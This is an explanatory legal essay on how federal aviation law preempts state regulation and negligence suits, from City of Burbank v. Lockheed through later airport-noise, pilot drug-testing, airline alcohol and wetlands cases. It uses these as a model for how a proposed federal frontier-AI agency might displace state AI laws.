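# Federal aviation preemption as a model for frontier AI oversight

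## How federal aviation law works and when it displaces state law

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the United States agency that approves aircraft, licenses pilots and airlines, and writes the safety rules for civil flight. Under several prominent 2026 proposals, Congress would create a similar agency for frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models of their time, with power to require tests of a model and to block or reverse its release. If Congress created such an agency, what would happen to state AI laws, and to lawsuits under state law when an AI system harms someone? The answer could affect many laws. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy that 41 states passed 107 laws relating directly to AI in 2024 alone.

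Aviation is a revealing comparison because its federal safety agency is old, large and powerful, yet courts still disagree about how much state law survives alongside it. They can disagree because Congress never specified in the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 (with its later amendments, the Aviation Act) whether states may make their own air-safety law.

### Express, conflict and field preemption

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under this clause. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, which Congress states in a statute's text, from implied preemption, which courts infer from a statute's structure and purpose. The two types of implied preemption are conflict preemption and field preemption.

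Pesticide law provides a recent example of express preemption. A federal statute forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. In the Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), seven of the nine justices held that this clause barred a Missouri man's claim that the label on the weedkiller Roundup, which he had used for about 20 years, should have carried a cancer warning. A jury had awarded him more than $1 million. No Missouri statute required the warning, but the federal clause also covered requirements imposed by a jury's verdict.

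Conflict preemption needs no such clause. It arises when a party cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. If an FAA rule required a crew to descend at once after losing cabin pressure, and a state law forbade any descent until the crew had briefed the passengers, no pilot could obey both. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has found compliance with both laws impossible even where a company could have asked federal officials for permission to follow the state rule, or could have stopped selling the product. A state law would obstruct a federal purpose if the FAA deliberately let manufacturers choose between two designs and the state banned one of them. A manufacturer could obey both governments by using the other design, but the state would have removed a choice the FAA meant to leave open.

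Field preemption is the broadest kind of preemption. It applies when courts conclude that Congress reserved a whole subject for federal law, either because federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state additions or because the federal interest is dominant. Nuclear safety is the standard example. Once a court finds that federal law occupies a field, any state rule within it is preempted, even one that is identical to the federal rule or stricter. The boundary of the field therefore matters as much as its existence. A field could be defined as "aviation safety", "the operation of aircraft in flight" or "aircraft noise", and these definitions would displace very different amounts of state law.

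Federal agencies, like Congress, can preempt state law. According to the National Academies' *Preemption*, a chapter in a legal digest on liability in aviation, an agency's measures do so only when they have the force of law and fall within the authority Congress gave the agency. Advice and voluntary guidance therefore do not preempt state law.

Since 1947, however, the Supreme Court has told judges to presume that a federal statute does not override the states' historic police powers, their general authority to protect health, safety and welfare, unless that was "the clear and manifest purpose of Congress". Accident law clearly falls within those powers. But the Court has invoked the presumption in some cases and ignored it in others. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), a case about state rules for shipping, the justices declined to start from the presumption where there was "a history of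 significant federal presence". Nine years later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, they applied it to drug labeling, which the federal government had regulated for more than a century. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the presumption's force in traditionally federal fields remains unclear. That uncertainty extends to aviation, which has been under federal regulation since 1926. An AI agency created now would have no comparable history, so *Locke* would be harder to cite against applying the presumption to federal AI law.

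### The parts of a negligence claim

States influence safety through direct regulation (statutes, local ordinances and agency orders) and through damages suits between private parties. These suits are most often for negligence and are brought under common law, which judges build up case by case, or under statutes that modify it. A verdict can change how companies behave much as a regulation does, because other companies will want to avoid paying damages too.

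To win a negligence suit, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty and breached it by falling short of the standard of care, which is the level of caution the duty demanded. The claimant must also show that the breach caused an injury and that the injury amounts to damages, meaning a loss that a court can compensate. The remedy is usually money.

A lawsuit over a flight can take its standard of care from federal law and its remedy from state law. In June 2020, a Mesa Airlines flight from Asheville, North Carolina, to Dallas lost cabin pressure, and the crew descended rapidly and diverted to Atlanta. Two passengers sued in Oklahoma, complaining that the captain had failed to warn them and had descended lower than necessary. Their alleged injuries included panic attacks and joint pain. An Oklahoma statute requires those who carry passengers for pay to use "the utmost care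 and diligence", while the FAA's general rule forbids only careless or reckless operation. In *Bradshaw v. American Airlines* (2024), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Oklahoma and five other states, held that the federal standard replaced Oklahoma's. It found no evidence that the airlines had violated the federal standard and ruled for them. Had the passengers shown a violation, they could still have sought damages under Oklahoma law.

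A claim can be split this way because the standard of care determines what the captain should have done, while the remedy determines what the airline now owes. State courts already borrow standards from elsewhere. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, an Oklahoma court can replace the ordinary duty of reasonable care with a duty in a statute and leave the rest of the common-law claim alone. There is also a practical reason to preserve the state remedy. Federal law gives airline passengers no damages claim for negligence, so if it displaced the state claim entirely, an injured passenger would have nothing to sue under. The National Academies cite the Aviation Act's requirement that airlines carry liability insurance for such suits as a further sign that Congress expected them.

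This shows that a court can make the split, but not that the Aviation Act requires it. Judge Eid, who dissented in part in *Bradshaw*, would have applied Oklahoma's standard and let a jury decide whether the airlines had met it. The choice of standard therefore determined whether the case ended before trial or went to a jury.

### What the FAA does

The FAA exercises most of its power by granting or withholding permission. *The Case for Federal Preemption of the Negligence Standard of Care*, a 2025 law review comment by Corwin, describes the sequence of approvals for a new aircraft. The FAA first issues a type certificate if it finds that the design meets its safety standards. To get a production certificate, the manufacturer must then show that its quality system will produce copies that match the approved design. Finally, each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that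 it conforms to the type and is safe to operate.

People and companies need certificates too. The FAA tests and licenses pilots and certifies mechanics and repair stations. Under the U.S. Code's *Air carrier operating certificates* section, it issues an airline a certificate after investigating and finding that the applicant is properly equipped and "able to operate safely".

In addition to issuing certificates, the FAA sets operating rules for flying in general, with further rules for charter flights and scheduled airlines. It also regulates the methods that mechanics must use. If an unsafe condition turns up after an aircraft is in service, the FAA issues a mandatory airworthiness directive. Its oversight can be very detailed. For example, it had approved the emergency checklist that the Mesa crew was using over North Carolina and Georgia. Inspectors in field and regional offices check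 compliance. The agency has about 45,000 employees and an annual budget of roughly $24 billion, and it handles more than 50,000 flights a day.

The statute allows the FAA to have qualified private persons, instead of its own employees, examine aircraft and report on them. The FAA can also grant exemptions from its rules when it finds that doing so serves the public interest.

### Why Congress passed the 1958 Act

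Federal control of flying is older than the Aviation Act. In 1926 Congress put a branch of the Commerce Department in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and setting traffic rules. Accidents in the 1930s, including the one that killed the football coach Knute Rockne, led to calls for more oversight and to a new statute in 1938. From 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Administration ran air traffic control and certification, while the Civil Aeronautics Board wrote safety rules and investigated accidents.

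Jets strained this arrangement. Corwin recounts that airliner speeds rose from about 180 to 480 miles per hour while traffic doubled, raising the risk of collision. Military and civilian aircraft also flew under separate rules, and a series of fatal collisions between them pushed Congress to act. The 1958 statute put civil aviation safety under a single independent body, the Federal Aviation Agency, which became the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967 when it moved into the new Department of Transportation.

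The history is strong evidence that Congress wanted one authority over the airspace, but weaker evidence that it also wanted to change what an injured passenger must prove in a state court. The divided rules that had contributed to the crashes were military and civilian, not those of different states. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe the agency's purpose as replacing state law with "a uniform and exclusive system" of federal regulation, and the Tenth Circuit attributes the same aim to Congress. But the phrase comes from the Supreme Court's 1973 opinion in *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal*, fifteen years after the statute.

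### The four texts

The later disputes depend on how four short passages are read. The first is the FAA's basic grant of authority, 49 U.S.C. § 44701 (*General requirements*), whose substance dates from 1958. It directs the agency to promote safe flight by prescribing "minimum standards required in the interest of safety" for the design, materials, construction and performance of aircraft, engines and propellers, and further minimum standards for matters such as inspection and overhaul. "Minimum" could mean a floor that states may exceed. It could also just describe the FAA's job of setting the least that every aircraft must satisfy, with no bearing on who else may regulate. The same section slightly supports the first reading, because it tells the FAA to consider an airline's duty to provide "the highest possible degree of safety", which goes beyond a minimum.

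The Act also has a savings clause, a provision that preserves other law. The 1958 version said that nothing in the Act would reduce or change "the remedies now existing at common law or by statute", and that the Act's own provisions were in addition to them. The current version, 49 U.S.C. § 40120(c), says only that a remedy under the aviation part of the Code "is in addition to any other remedies provided by law". Congress changed the wording in 1994 when it reorganized the whole transportation title "without substantive change". According to the official note, the edits were meant to remove unnecessary words and improve clarity. Courts therefore treat the two versions as equivalent, and anyone arguing for state law can still cite the older reference to common law. A central dispute between courts is whether "remedies" means only the money awarded at the end of a lawsuit or the whole claim,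 including the standard of care.

The third text is an express preemption clause, but it covers economic regulation. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed most federal control over domestic air fares and routes, and Congress did not want the states to regulate them instead. Under 49 U.S.C. § 41713, *Preemption of authority over prices, routes, and service*, a state may not enact or enforce a law "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". The clause does not mention safety. In 1994 Congress added a paragraph on air carriers' cargo, including cargo that they move by truck, and preserved the states' authority over the safety of motor vehicles. Congress therefore addressed state safety powers for motor vehicles, but it wrote no comparable provision preserving or preempting them for aircraft.

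The last text is an FAA regulation, *Careless or reckless operation* (14 C.F.R. § 91.13), which prohibits operating an aircraft "in a careless or reckless manner so as to endanger" another person's life or property. A parallel paragraph covers aircraft moving on the ground at airports. The rule is important because a court that wants a purely federal standard of care can apply it wherever no specific FAA rule covers the situation. However, it applies only to those who "operate" an aircraft, which includes pilots and airlines but not, at least in any ordinary sense, a company that designed a faulty fuel system years earlier.

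No clause in the Aviation Act expressly preempts state safety law, as the Tenth Circuit acknowledged before finding that the Act does so by implication. A 2024 amendment comes close on one narrow point, giving the FAA "exclusive authority" to write regulations assuring the cybersecurity of civil aircraft, engines and propellers. A manufacturer could cite that phrase against a state cybersecurity rule. But the provision does not mention states, and its instruction to consult the heads of other agencies suggests that Congress was mainly dividing work within the federal government. In all other areas of air safety, a court that displaces state law has to infer that Congress intended it.

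## City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal and the aircraft noise curfew

The Supreme Court has decided only once whether the Aviation Act reserves a whole subject for federal law, in *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), a case about aircraft noise. The Court voted 5–4 to strike down the California city's night curfew on jets. Lower courts have since relied on the opinion in negligence suits about air safety, so it matters how far its reasoning extends beyond noise.

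### The ordinance and its effects

Jets began to use Hollywood-Burbank Airport regularly in about 1965, according to the argument transcript of *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal, Inc.* (1973). The airport stood in a crowded part of greater Los Angeles, mostly inside Burbank, a city of about 95,000 people. From 1967, the chief of the FAA's control tower issued orders steering jets toward particular runways to reduce noise. The last order, in September 1969, made a westward runway the preferred one for departures between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Planes that used it did not pass over Burbank, but they exposed other neighborhoods to their noise.

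That same month Burbank's city attorney advised that the city had no power to restrict flights, because the state and federal governments had preempted the subject. The city council nevertheless adopted the ordinance of March 31, 1970, which made it unlawful for a pilot to take off in a "pure jet" between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., and unlawful for the airport's operator to allow it. The police could approve emergency flights.

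The council had reason to regulate takeoffs instead of flight, because federal courts had already struck down noise ordinances in two communities near New York's Kennedy airport. Cedarhurst had banned low overflights, and Hempstead had limited the noise that could reach the ground. According to a comment in the *N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change*, also titled *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal, Inc.*, Burbank hoped its curfew would survive if the city presented it as a rule about the use of land inside its own borders.

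The curfew affected very little traffic. *Lockheed Air Terminal, Inc. v. City of Burbank* (C.D. Cal. 1970) identifies one scheduled flight within the banned hours, a Pacific Southwest Airlines jet that left for San Diego at 11:30 every Sunday night. It came from Oakland, so the whole route lay within California. At least three corporate jets a week also took off at night. The city classed a 6:40 a.m. weekday charter for a Lockheed company as an emergency flight and let it continue.

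Lockheed Air Terminal, a private company, owned and ran the airport, while state or local governments owned nearly every other American airport with scheduled airline service. Burbank was therefore imposing its curfew on an unwilling owner. Lockheed and Pacific Southwest sued, and the airlines' trade association joined them.

Judge Crary, who heard the case, assessed the ordinance as if cities nationwide had copied it, as aviation industry witnesses had testified they would. On that assumption, airlines would have to cancel or reschedule about 1,009 flights and lose about 1,370 more operations because aircraft would be in the wrong places. Night flights carried about 48% of air mail and 42% of air freight. Continental Airlines expected its costs to rise by a quarter.

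Judge Crary also found that airlines would bunch their flights into the hours just before the curfew, worsening congestion and increasing noise when it annoyed neighbors most. No one contradicted the evidence, but it was a prediction about a nationwide set of curfews. Burbank's curfew affected only one scheduled flight, on Sundays, and could hardly have caused bunching by itself. At least one of the judge's examples also assumed a stricter rule than Burbank's. He reasoned that if Seattle had the same curfew, no jet could leave either city for the other after 7 p.m. because it would arrive too late. Burbank's ordinance banned only takeoffs, so a late arrival would have been lawful.

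The judge held that federal law preempted the ordinance and that the ordinance violated the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over interstate commerce and which courts read as a limit on state laws that burden it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed about preemption and also found that the ordinance conflicted with the FAA's runway order. The Supreme Court majority relied only on field preemption and did not decide the other grounds.

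### The government changes sides

The FAA had filed briefs against the ordinance in both lower courts, but by the Supreme Court argument in February 1973, the federal government supported Burbank. Daniel Friedman, who argued for the government, said that the Departments of Transportation and Justice had studied the legislative history in depth and unanimously concluded that the earlier position was wrong.

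The government now argued that local authorities could control noise at the airport but not aircraft in flight. Friedman pointed out that in 1972 Congress had ordered a study of further measures available to "airport operators and local governments" for controlling aircraft noise. He argued that it would be odd for Congress to ask what local governments could do if it had just taken away their power to do anything.

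Warren Christopher, arguing for the airlines and the airport, answered with a hypothetical flight from Burbank to San Francisco. The airline might file its flight plan 30 days ahead. On the day of the flight, the pilot would need the FAA tower's permission to taxi and again to take off, and FAA controllers might hold the plane on the ground because of weather or congestion elsewhere. Christopher said the tower was a valve controlling access to the airspace, so a city that restricted takeoff hours also restricted use of the airspace.

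One justice questioned this account of federal control, pointing out that ships also have federal licenses and licensed crews, yet the Court had let Detroit enforce its smoke ordinance against them in *Huron Portland Cement Co. v. Detroit* (1960). Christopher replied that the federal shipping rules in that case dealt only with safety, whereas the FAA also had to weigh the environment. His answer suggests that a federal license does not by itself free its holder from local law, and that field preemption depends on whether the federal scheme covers the concern that the local law addresses. In 1968 Congress had told the FAA to deal with aircraft noise, which made Burbank's case much harder to defend than Detroit's.

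### How the majority reached preemption

Justice Douglas's majority opinion began with the 1958 statute, in which Congress declared "complete and exclusive national sovereignty" over the country's airspace and gave the FAA broad authority over its use. The agency was to keep aircraft safe, ensure efficient use of the airspace and protect people and property on the ground. The Solicitor General conceded that states could not engage in "airspace management". Douglas called this a "fatal concession", because the findings on flight bunching indicated that widespread curfews would interfere with that management.

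He then connected noise with flight by quoting the judge in the Hempstead case, who had written that an aircraft and its noise are "indivisible", so a town that excludes the noise also excludes the aircraft.

The 1968 noise amendment directed the FAA to write rules for "the control and abatement of aircraft noise and sonic boom". While Congress was considering it, Secretary of Transportation Boyd wrote to the Senate committee that federal law already preempted noise regulation "insofar as it involves controlling the flight of aircraft". He said the bill would expand the federal role without changing that preemption. The committee adopted his view in its report.

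Congress added the Noise Control Act in October 1972, seven months after the Ninth Circuit ruled. Under the act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would propose noise rules, and the FAA had to publish them within 30 days and begin a public hearing within another 60. The FAA then had to adopt the proposal, modify it, or explain publicly why it was doing neither. If the EPA thought the outcome left the public unprotected, it could ask for a review. The FAA also could not approve a new aircraft design that could be made substantially quieter until it had set noise standards for that design. Douglas concluded that federal regulation was so pervasive that it left no room for "local curfews or other local controls".

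To illustrate federal control, Justice Douglas quoted Justice Jackson's concurring opinion in *Northwest Airlines, Inc. v. Minnesota* (1944), a U.S. Supreme Court case. Jackson had written that "Planes do not wander about in the sky like vagrant clouds". They fly by federal permission, after federal inspection, with federally certified crews, and are under detailed federal control from the moment they taxi onto a runway. But Jackson wrote this 14 years before the Aviation Act, in a dispute about taxes. Minnesota had taxed an airline's entire fleet, although only 14% of the airline's scheduled route mileage lay in the state. The Court upheld the tax, and Jackson agreed with the result because Minnesota was the fleet's home port. Immediately after describing federal control of flight, he observed that Congress had not extended that control to taxation, a qualification Douglas did not quote.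 Jackson evidently thought that close federal supervision of flying could coexist with state power over another part of the airline business.

Douglas's last argument concerned the FAA's duty to balance safety, efficient use of the airspace and the protection of people on the ground. Any noise rule also had to be consistent with the "highest degree of safety". Because a change to one of these factors affects the others, he reasoned, a single national system had to set the balance. The agency's experience supported him. To prevent congestion, it sometimes held planes on the ground at one airport because of conditions at another. In 1970 it had moved this coordination to a central facility because no regional center had enough information to judge the whole system. In 1960 it had also rejected a proposed night restriction on jets at Los Angeles, and it consistently opposed curfews that it did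 not manage.

The bunching argument would fit obstacle preemption at least as well as field preemption, since it is about local rules that make the FAA's job harder. Under an obstacle theory, Burbank could have answered that its curfew affected one scheduled flight a week and disrupted nothing. Once the Court held that federal law occupied the field, the size of the disruption no longer mattered.

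### Preemption without a clause or finished rules

The 1972 Act contained no preemption clause covering aircraft noise. The Senate had passed a version with one, but the final statute, which combined provisions from both houses, did not include it. The omission could suggest that Congress had considered and rejected preemption. Douglas relied instead on what two members said before the final votes. Representative Staggers, who chaired the House committee responsible for the bill, said of attempts by some cities and states to pass noise rules, "Certainly we do not want that to happen". Senator Tunney listed curfews among the measures that the EPA might propose to the FAA. Douglas gave these statements weight because both men sat on committees that had handled the legislation.

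When the Supreme Court ruled against Burbank's curfew in May 1973, much of the federal noise regulation did not yet exist, and residents had no federal rule to replace the curfew. The FAA had noise standards for new types of subsonic jet, and in January it had announced that it was considering limits on the noise of airlines' whole fleets. The EPA's noise study was not due until July. Douglas admitted that no one knew what the eventual remedy would be for the "tens of thousands of people" who lived with the noise.

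Field preemption depends on how much authority Congress has given an agency, whether or not the agency has used it. Judge Crary had cited a 1926 Supreme Court decision that barred Georgia from requiring a particular kind of firebox door on locomotives. The Court held that it made no difference whether federal regulators had required such a door, because Congress had given them authority over the whole subject. Under this reasoning, a detailed federal AI statute could displace state safety rules on the day it took effect, before the new agency had written any standards.

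However, Douglas also wrote that earlier preemption cases were "not precise guidelines", because each depends on the "peculiarities and special features" of the federal scheme before the court. He was explaining why the precedents did not settle the curfew dispute. The same caution applies to using his opinion to settle a dispute about another statute, or even about another part of the Aviation Act.

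### The dissent

Justice Rehnquist dissented, joined by Justices Stewart, White and Marshall. His strongest evidence was the House and Senate committee reports on the 1972 Act, in which both committees wrote that they did not intend "to alter in any way" the existing relationship between federal and local authority over aircraft noise. He thought remarks by two individual members of Congress could not outweigh those reports.

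Douglas answered that if Congress wanted to preserve the existing relationship, and federal law had already displaced local noise control before 1972, then Congress had preserved that displacement. The same Senate report stated that states could not set noise emission standards for aircraft unless they were identical to the federal ones. Both sides therefore accepted that Congress had meant to leave the division of power unchanged, but they disagreed about what that division had been.

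On that question Rehnquist went back to the earlier statutes. He found that in 1958 Congress had been concerned with air safety and aircraft in flight, not noise. The bill's author, Senator Monroney, had said that the FAA would not control the "ground space" of airports. A House committee that later studied jet noise concluded that local authorities kept the power to protect their citizens from it until the federal government acted. The House committee had described the aim of the 1968 amendment as reducing noise "at its source", which Rehnquist took to mean quieter engines and airframes. He argued that Congress had given the federal government exclusive control of that technology but had not forbidden a city to decide when jets could use its local airport.

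Rehnquist based this reading on the presumption against preemption. Because local authorities had long controlled loud noise as a nuisance, he required clear evidence that Congress had taken that power away. He also argued that Congress could override a decision that wrongly upheld a local law, but a city could do nothing about one that wrongly struck its law down. He noted that a city could apparently refuse the zoning for a new airport because of noise, and he saw no good reason why it could not take the much milder step of limiting night takeoffs.

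Commentators at the time found the legislative history less clear than either opinion suggested. The *N.Y.U. Review* comment judged it inconclusive and criticized the weight Douglas gave to "airspace management", since Congress had not shown that it attached special importance to the term. *Federal Pre-emption and Airport Noise Control* (*Urban Law Annual*, 1974) defended the result. It conceded that Congress did not intend the 1958 Act alone to preempt noise control, and that the later history would support either side, but it found national uniformity and the breadth of federal regulation sufficient for preemption. It also objected that if Congress had to express its intent to preempt, courts would never need to infer it. This is a little unfair to Rehnquist, who accepted that Congress had preempted state regulation of aircraft in flight without an express clause.

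In his dissent, Rehnquist wrote that Congress had wanted in 1958 "to regulate federally all aspects of air safety", a remark that has mattered well beyond noise. A party who argues that federal law occupies the field of air safety can therefore quote the dissent as well as the majority. But Rehnquist was contrasting safety with noise, and the case did not raise the question of whether a jury could apply a state standard of care after a crash.

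### What the decision left open

The Court held that a city may not use its police power to impose a curfew on jets at an airport within its borders. Douglas's reference to "other local controls" extends the reasoning to other direct local regulation of aircraft noise. No one in the case was seeking damages for injuries from unsafe flying. Neither opinion mentions the Aviation Act's savings clause, though Judge Crary had acknowledged it in the trial court and still found preemption.

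Property owners could already win compensation for aircraft noise even though the federal government controlled flight. In *Griggs v. Allegheny County* (1962), the Supreme Court required the county that owned Pittsburgh's airport to compensate a homeowner whose chimney planes sometimes cleared by about 11 feet. The justices in *Burbank* did not question that kind of liability, but it is only a partial guide to crash lawsuits. The homeowner sought compensation for the taking of his property, so he did not have to prove that anyone had flown carelessly, and the Court did not have to choose between a federal and a state standard of care.

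The Court also left open the large question of what a city may do when it owns the airport. Secretary Boyd had told the Senate in a 1968 letter that airport owners could refuse aircraft because of noise, as long as they did not discriminate. Christopher linked this to *Griggs*, arguing that an owner who has to pay for the noise needs some power to limit it. The government argued that the letter supported Burbank too, since Congress had assumed that local governments owned the airports and had not separated their powers as owners from their powers as regulators. Rehnquist agreed that the distinction made little sense. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to think that Congress would let every airport except Hollywood-Burbank have a curfew.

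Douglas addressed the point in footnote 14, noting that many cities own airports in another jurisdiction's territory. Cincinnati's main airport, for example, is in Kentucky. A city's rights as a landlord may therefore differ from its power to regulate. The Court ruled only on the power to regulate and expressly declined to say what limits apply to a city as an airport's owner.

That reservation could have exempted most airports from the ruling. One justice estimated at oral argument that government bodies ran 99.5% of the country's airports. Commentators doubted that these owners would fare much better than Burbank. The *N.Y.U. Review* comment predicted that the Court would extend its holding to them. The *Urban Law Annual* comment cited San Diego, where in 1967 the airport's attorney had proposed limiting its hours. The city abandoned the plan after the FAA warned that it would violate the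 terms of a federal airport grant. Lower courts soon had to decide how much control over noise an airport's owner keeps.

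## State and local aviation rules since Burbank

Since 1973 courts have agreed more about direct state regulation of aviation than about damages suits. They strike down state rules that govern flight safety, and they often uphold general land-use and environmental laws that also apply to airports. A government that owns an airport also has more power over its noise than a city like Burbank, which tried to regulate an airport it did not own.

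### What an airport's owner may do

The question the *Burbank* majority had left open reached a federal appeals court in 1977 because of the Concorde, the supersonic airliner built by Britain and France. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which ran Kennedy airport, had since 1958 refused any aircraft louder than a fixed limit, set so that a jet would bother people no more than a large propeller plane. In February 1976 the Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, let British Airways and Air France each fly the Concorde to Kennedy up to twice a day for a 16-month trial. Five weeks later the Port Authority banned the plane while it studied the Concorde's low-pitched rumble, which it thought the existing limit might not capture.

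A trial judge held that Coleman's order preempted the ban. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, reversed him in June. Its opinion in *British Airways Board v. Port Authority of New York* (1977) recounts that Coleman had acknowledged that an airport's owner could refuse landing rights, and that the government said in the case that it had no power to override owners' noise rules. The judges also relied on what Secretary Boyd had told the Senate in 1968 about owners' powers.

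The court explained why it treated airport owners differently from other local governments, a distinction Rehnquist had thought made little sense. If every town under a flight path could limit noise, the rule for a given flight might depend "on which way the wind was blowing". An airport, by contrast, has a single operator, who controls its location, gains from its traffic and must compensate neighbors under *Griggs*. The court assumed that such an operator would weigh the benefits of a new service against its costs. That is plausible for a large regional body like the Port Authority, but less so for a small town that owns an airport used mainly by visitors, because the voters there are the ones who hear the planes.

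An airport owner may adopt only "reasonable, nonarbitrary and non-discriminatory" noise rules, and the Port Authority soon exceeded that power. In July 1977 it extended its temporary ban indefinitely. Its consultant had worked out how to relate household rattling to the Concorde's noise, but the Authority never paid for the further research needed to relate the rattling to annoyance. The airlines had data going back to 1974 showing that the plane could meet the existing limit. In September, in its second *British Airways Board v. Port Authority of New York* decision (1977), the Second Circuit barred the Authority from excluding the Concorde until it adopted a reasonable noise rule that all aircraft had an equal chance to meet. An owner therefore could not exclude an aircraft indefinitely while it studied what standard to set.

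Congress later restricted airport owners too. Under the Airport Noise and Capacity Act of 1990, they need a detailed study and FAA approval before they can limit access because of noise, as AIN's *Appeals Court Blocks HTO Restriction* (2016) explains. The town of East Hampton, a summer resort about 100 miles east of New York City, tried to limit access to its own airport without either. In April 2015 it adopted three restrictions, which General Aviation News (2017) lists as a curfew from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., a longer curfew for "noisy" aircraft, and a summer limit of one trip a week for those aircraft.

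The trial judge assessed the restrictions much as the court had assessed the Concorde ban. She blocked only the weekly limit, because it was probably an unreasonable use of the town's powers as owner, according to Justia's *Friends of The East Hampton Airport v. Town of East Hampton* (2016). By then those powers had a basis in statute, because the Airline Deregulation Act exempts them from its preemption clause. On appeal, the Second Circuit blocked all three restrictions without judging whether they were wise. It held that owners who skip the 1990 Act's procedures "cannot claim the proprietor exception to federal preemption".

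East Hampton had relied on an FAA memo to its congressman, which said that the town could adopt reasonable restrictions without federal review, as The East Hampton Star's *Airport Curfew Tossed* reports. The memo did not help in 2016, because the court read the 1990 Act to cover every public airport owner, whether or not the airport took federal money. The government's view had helped the Port Authority in 1977 because it matched the court's own reading of the statutes. The Committee to Stop Airport Expansion (CSAE, 2017) urged the Supreme Court to hear the East Hampton case, arguing that Congress had cared about the national commercial network and that towns should keep control over the thousands of small fields used for local and recreational flying. The justices left the ruling in place.

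### Drug tests and drinks

States have done worse when regulating pilots and cabin crew. Rhode Island generally forbade employers to require urine or blood tests as a condition of keeping a job. An employer could test a worker only if it had specific reasons to believe that drugs were impairing the worker's performance and the test was part of a genuine rehabilitation program. In September 1987, police told Pan Am Express that one of its pilots, Timothy French, might have used marijuana off duty. The airline ordered a urine test. French refused, citing the state law, and the airline fired him.

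In *French v. Pan Am Express, Inc.* (1989), the First Circuit ruled against French, holding that Congress had reserved pilot qualification for federal law. Federal officials certify pilots, set their medical standards, re-examine them and forbid them to fly while impaired by drugs. If states could add their own rules, the court reasoned, a pilot flying from Providence to Baltimore to Miami might be subject to testing in Maryland but not in Rhode Island or Florida. French argued that his state's requirement of reasonable grounds for testing was consistent with federal policy. The court accepted that this might be true but said it made no difference once federal law occupied the field.

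The federal rules of the time did not cover the test that Pan Am wanted. They let the FAA demand the results of tests taken within four hours of a flight, but they did not tell an airline what to do about a tip that a pilot had smoked marijuana off duty. As in *Burbank*, the court gave more weight to the breadth of federal authority than to any one rule. The gap soon closed, as the FAA began prescribing drug tests for aviation workers in 1988. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, later called provisions preempting state law "abundant" in this area. *French* now matters mostly for its reasoning. Later courts list it among the decisions holding that federal law occupies all of air safety, but it described a narrower field, "pilot regulation related to air safety".

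New Mexico's dispute with US Airways began after Dana Papst flew from Phoenix to Albuquerque in November 2006, allegedly drinking on the plane. About three hours after he got off, he caused a car crash that killed him and five other people. His blood alcohol level was about 0.329%, roughly four times the usual legal limit for driving. The FAA investigated and took no action against the airline. New Mexico ordered US Airways to stop serving alcohol in the state without a license, then gave it a temporary one. In June 2007 the state declined to extend that license because the airline's training for alcohol servers did not meet state requirements. That November it rejected the airline's license application, citing Papst's crash and a second passenger's arrest for drunk driving.

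When US Airways challenged New Mexico's alcohol rules, the trial judge thought that the relevant field was alcohol service on aircraft and that Congress had not occupied it. In *US Airways, Inc. v. O'Donnell* (2010), the Tenth Circuit defined the field as aviation safety and held that federal law occupied it. A brief by the United States (2009) supported the airline and argued that the Airline Deregulation Act also expressly preempted the state's rules, but the court did not need to decide that point. An FAA rule already forbade airlines to serve anyone who appeared intoxicated. When the agency wrote that rule in 1960, it considered banning alcohol on board altogether and noted that passengers might respond by drinking too much before the flight.

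One fair objection is that New Mexico was worried about road safety. The FAA had said in 1960 that it was responsible only for air safety, not the "social or moral aspects" of drinking, so it had never tried to solve the problem that killed six people near Albuquerque. The court is more convincing on training than on serving drinks, because federal law certifies flight attendants and prescribes their training in detail, and New Mexico was adding another qualification for the same crews, as Rhode Island had for pilots.

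The Tenth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court instead of striking the rules down outright. The Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition, gives states special power over liquor, and the trial court had to weigh that power against the federal interest in air safety. Few other state safety rules could claim such protection. The Tenth Circuit also distinguished its 1993 decision to let a damages suit go ahead, reasoning that New Mexico was imposing "substantive requirements" instead of preserving a remedy. But 14 years after *O'Donnell*, it applied that ruling to a damages suit in *Bradshaw*.

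Courts sometimes strike down state aviation rules without inferring that federal safety law preempts them. After airlines kept passengers on grounded planes for hours in the winter of 2006–07, some without food or water, New York required airlines to provide power, working toilets, food and drinking water on any plane delayed for more than three hours. In *Air Transport Ass'n of America v. Cuomo* (2008), the Second Circuit held that the Airline Deregulation Act expressly preempted the law because it regulated airline "service". New York argued that the law protected health, but the court found no exception for health in the preemption clause. At least nine other states had proposed similar laws, and the court noted that it would not matter if they all required the same things. The court added that the Aviation Act might also preempt New York's law by implication, but did not decide the question.

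### The two-step test

Three years later, the Second Circuit decided a case brought by Goodspeed Airport, a small private airfield in East Haddam, Connecticut. The airport wanted to cut down trees on its own land because some of them rose into the airspace that FAA rules define around a runway. The trees stood in protected wetlands, where state and local law required a permit, and the airport sued for the right to cut them without one.

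In *Goodspeed Airport v. East Haddam* (2011), the Second Circuit held that Congress had occupied the field of air safety, but that Connecticut's environmental permit rule did not intrude on that field far enough to be preempted. The court relied on both the rule's purpose and its effect. The state's environmental laws did not mention airports or aviation, and they only required the airport to apply for a permit before removing trees. The FAA did not license the airport, and when the trial judge asked the federal government about the trees, it disclaimed any authority to order their removal. The appeals court left open what would happen if the FAA had declared the trees a hazard and ordered the airport to cut them.

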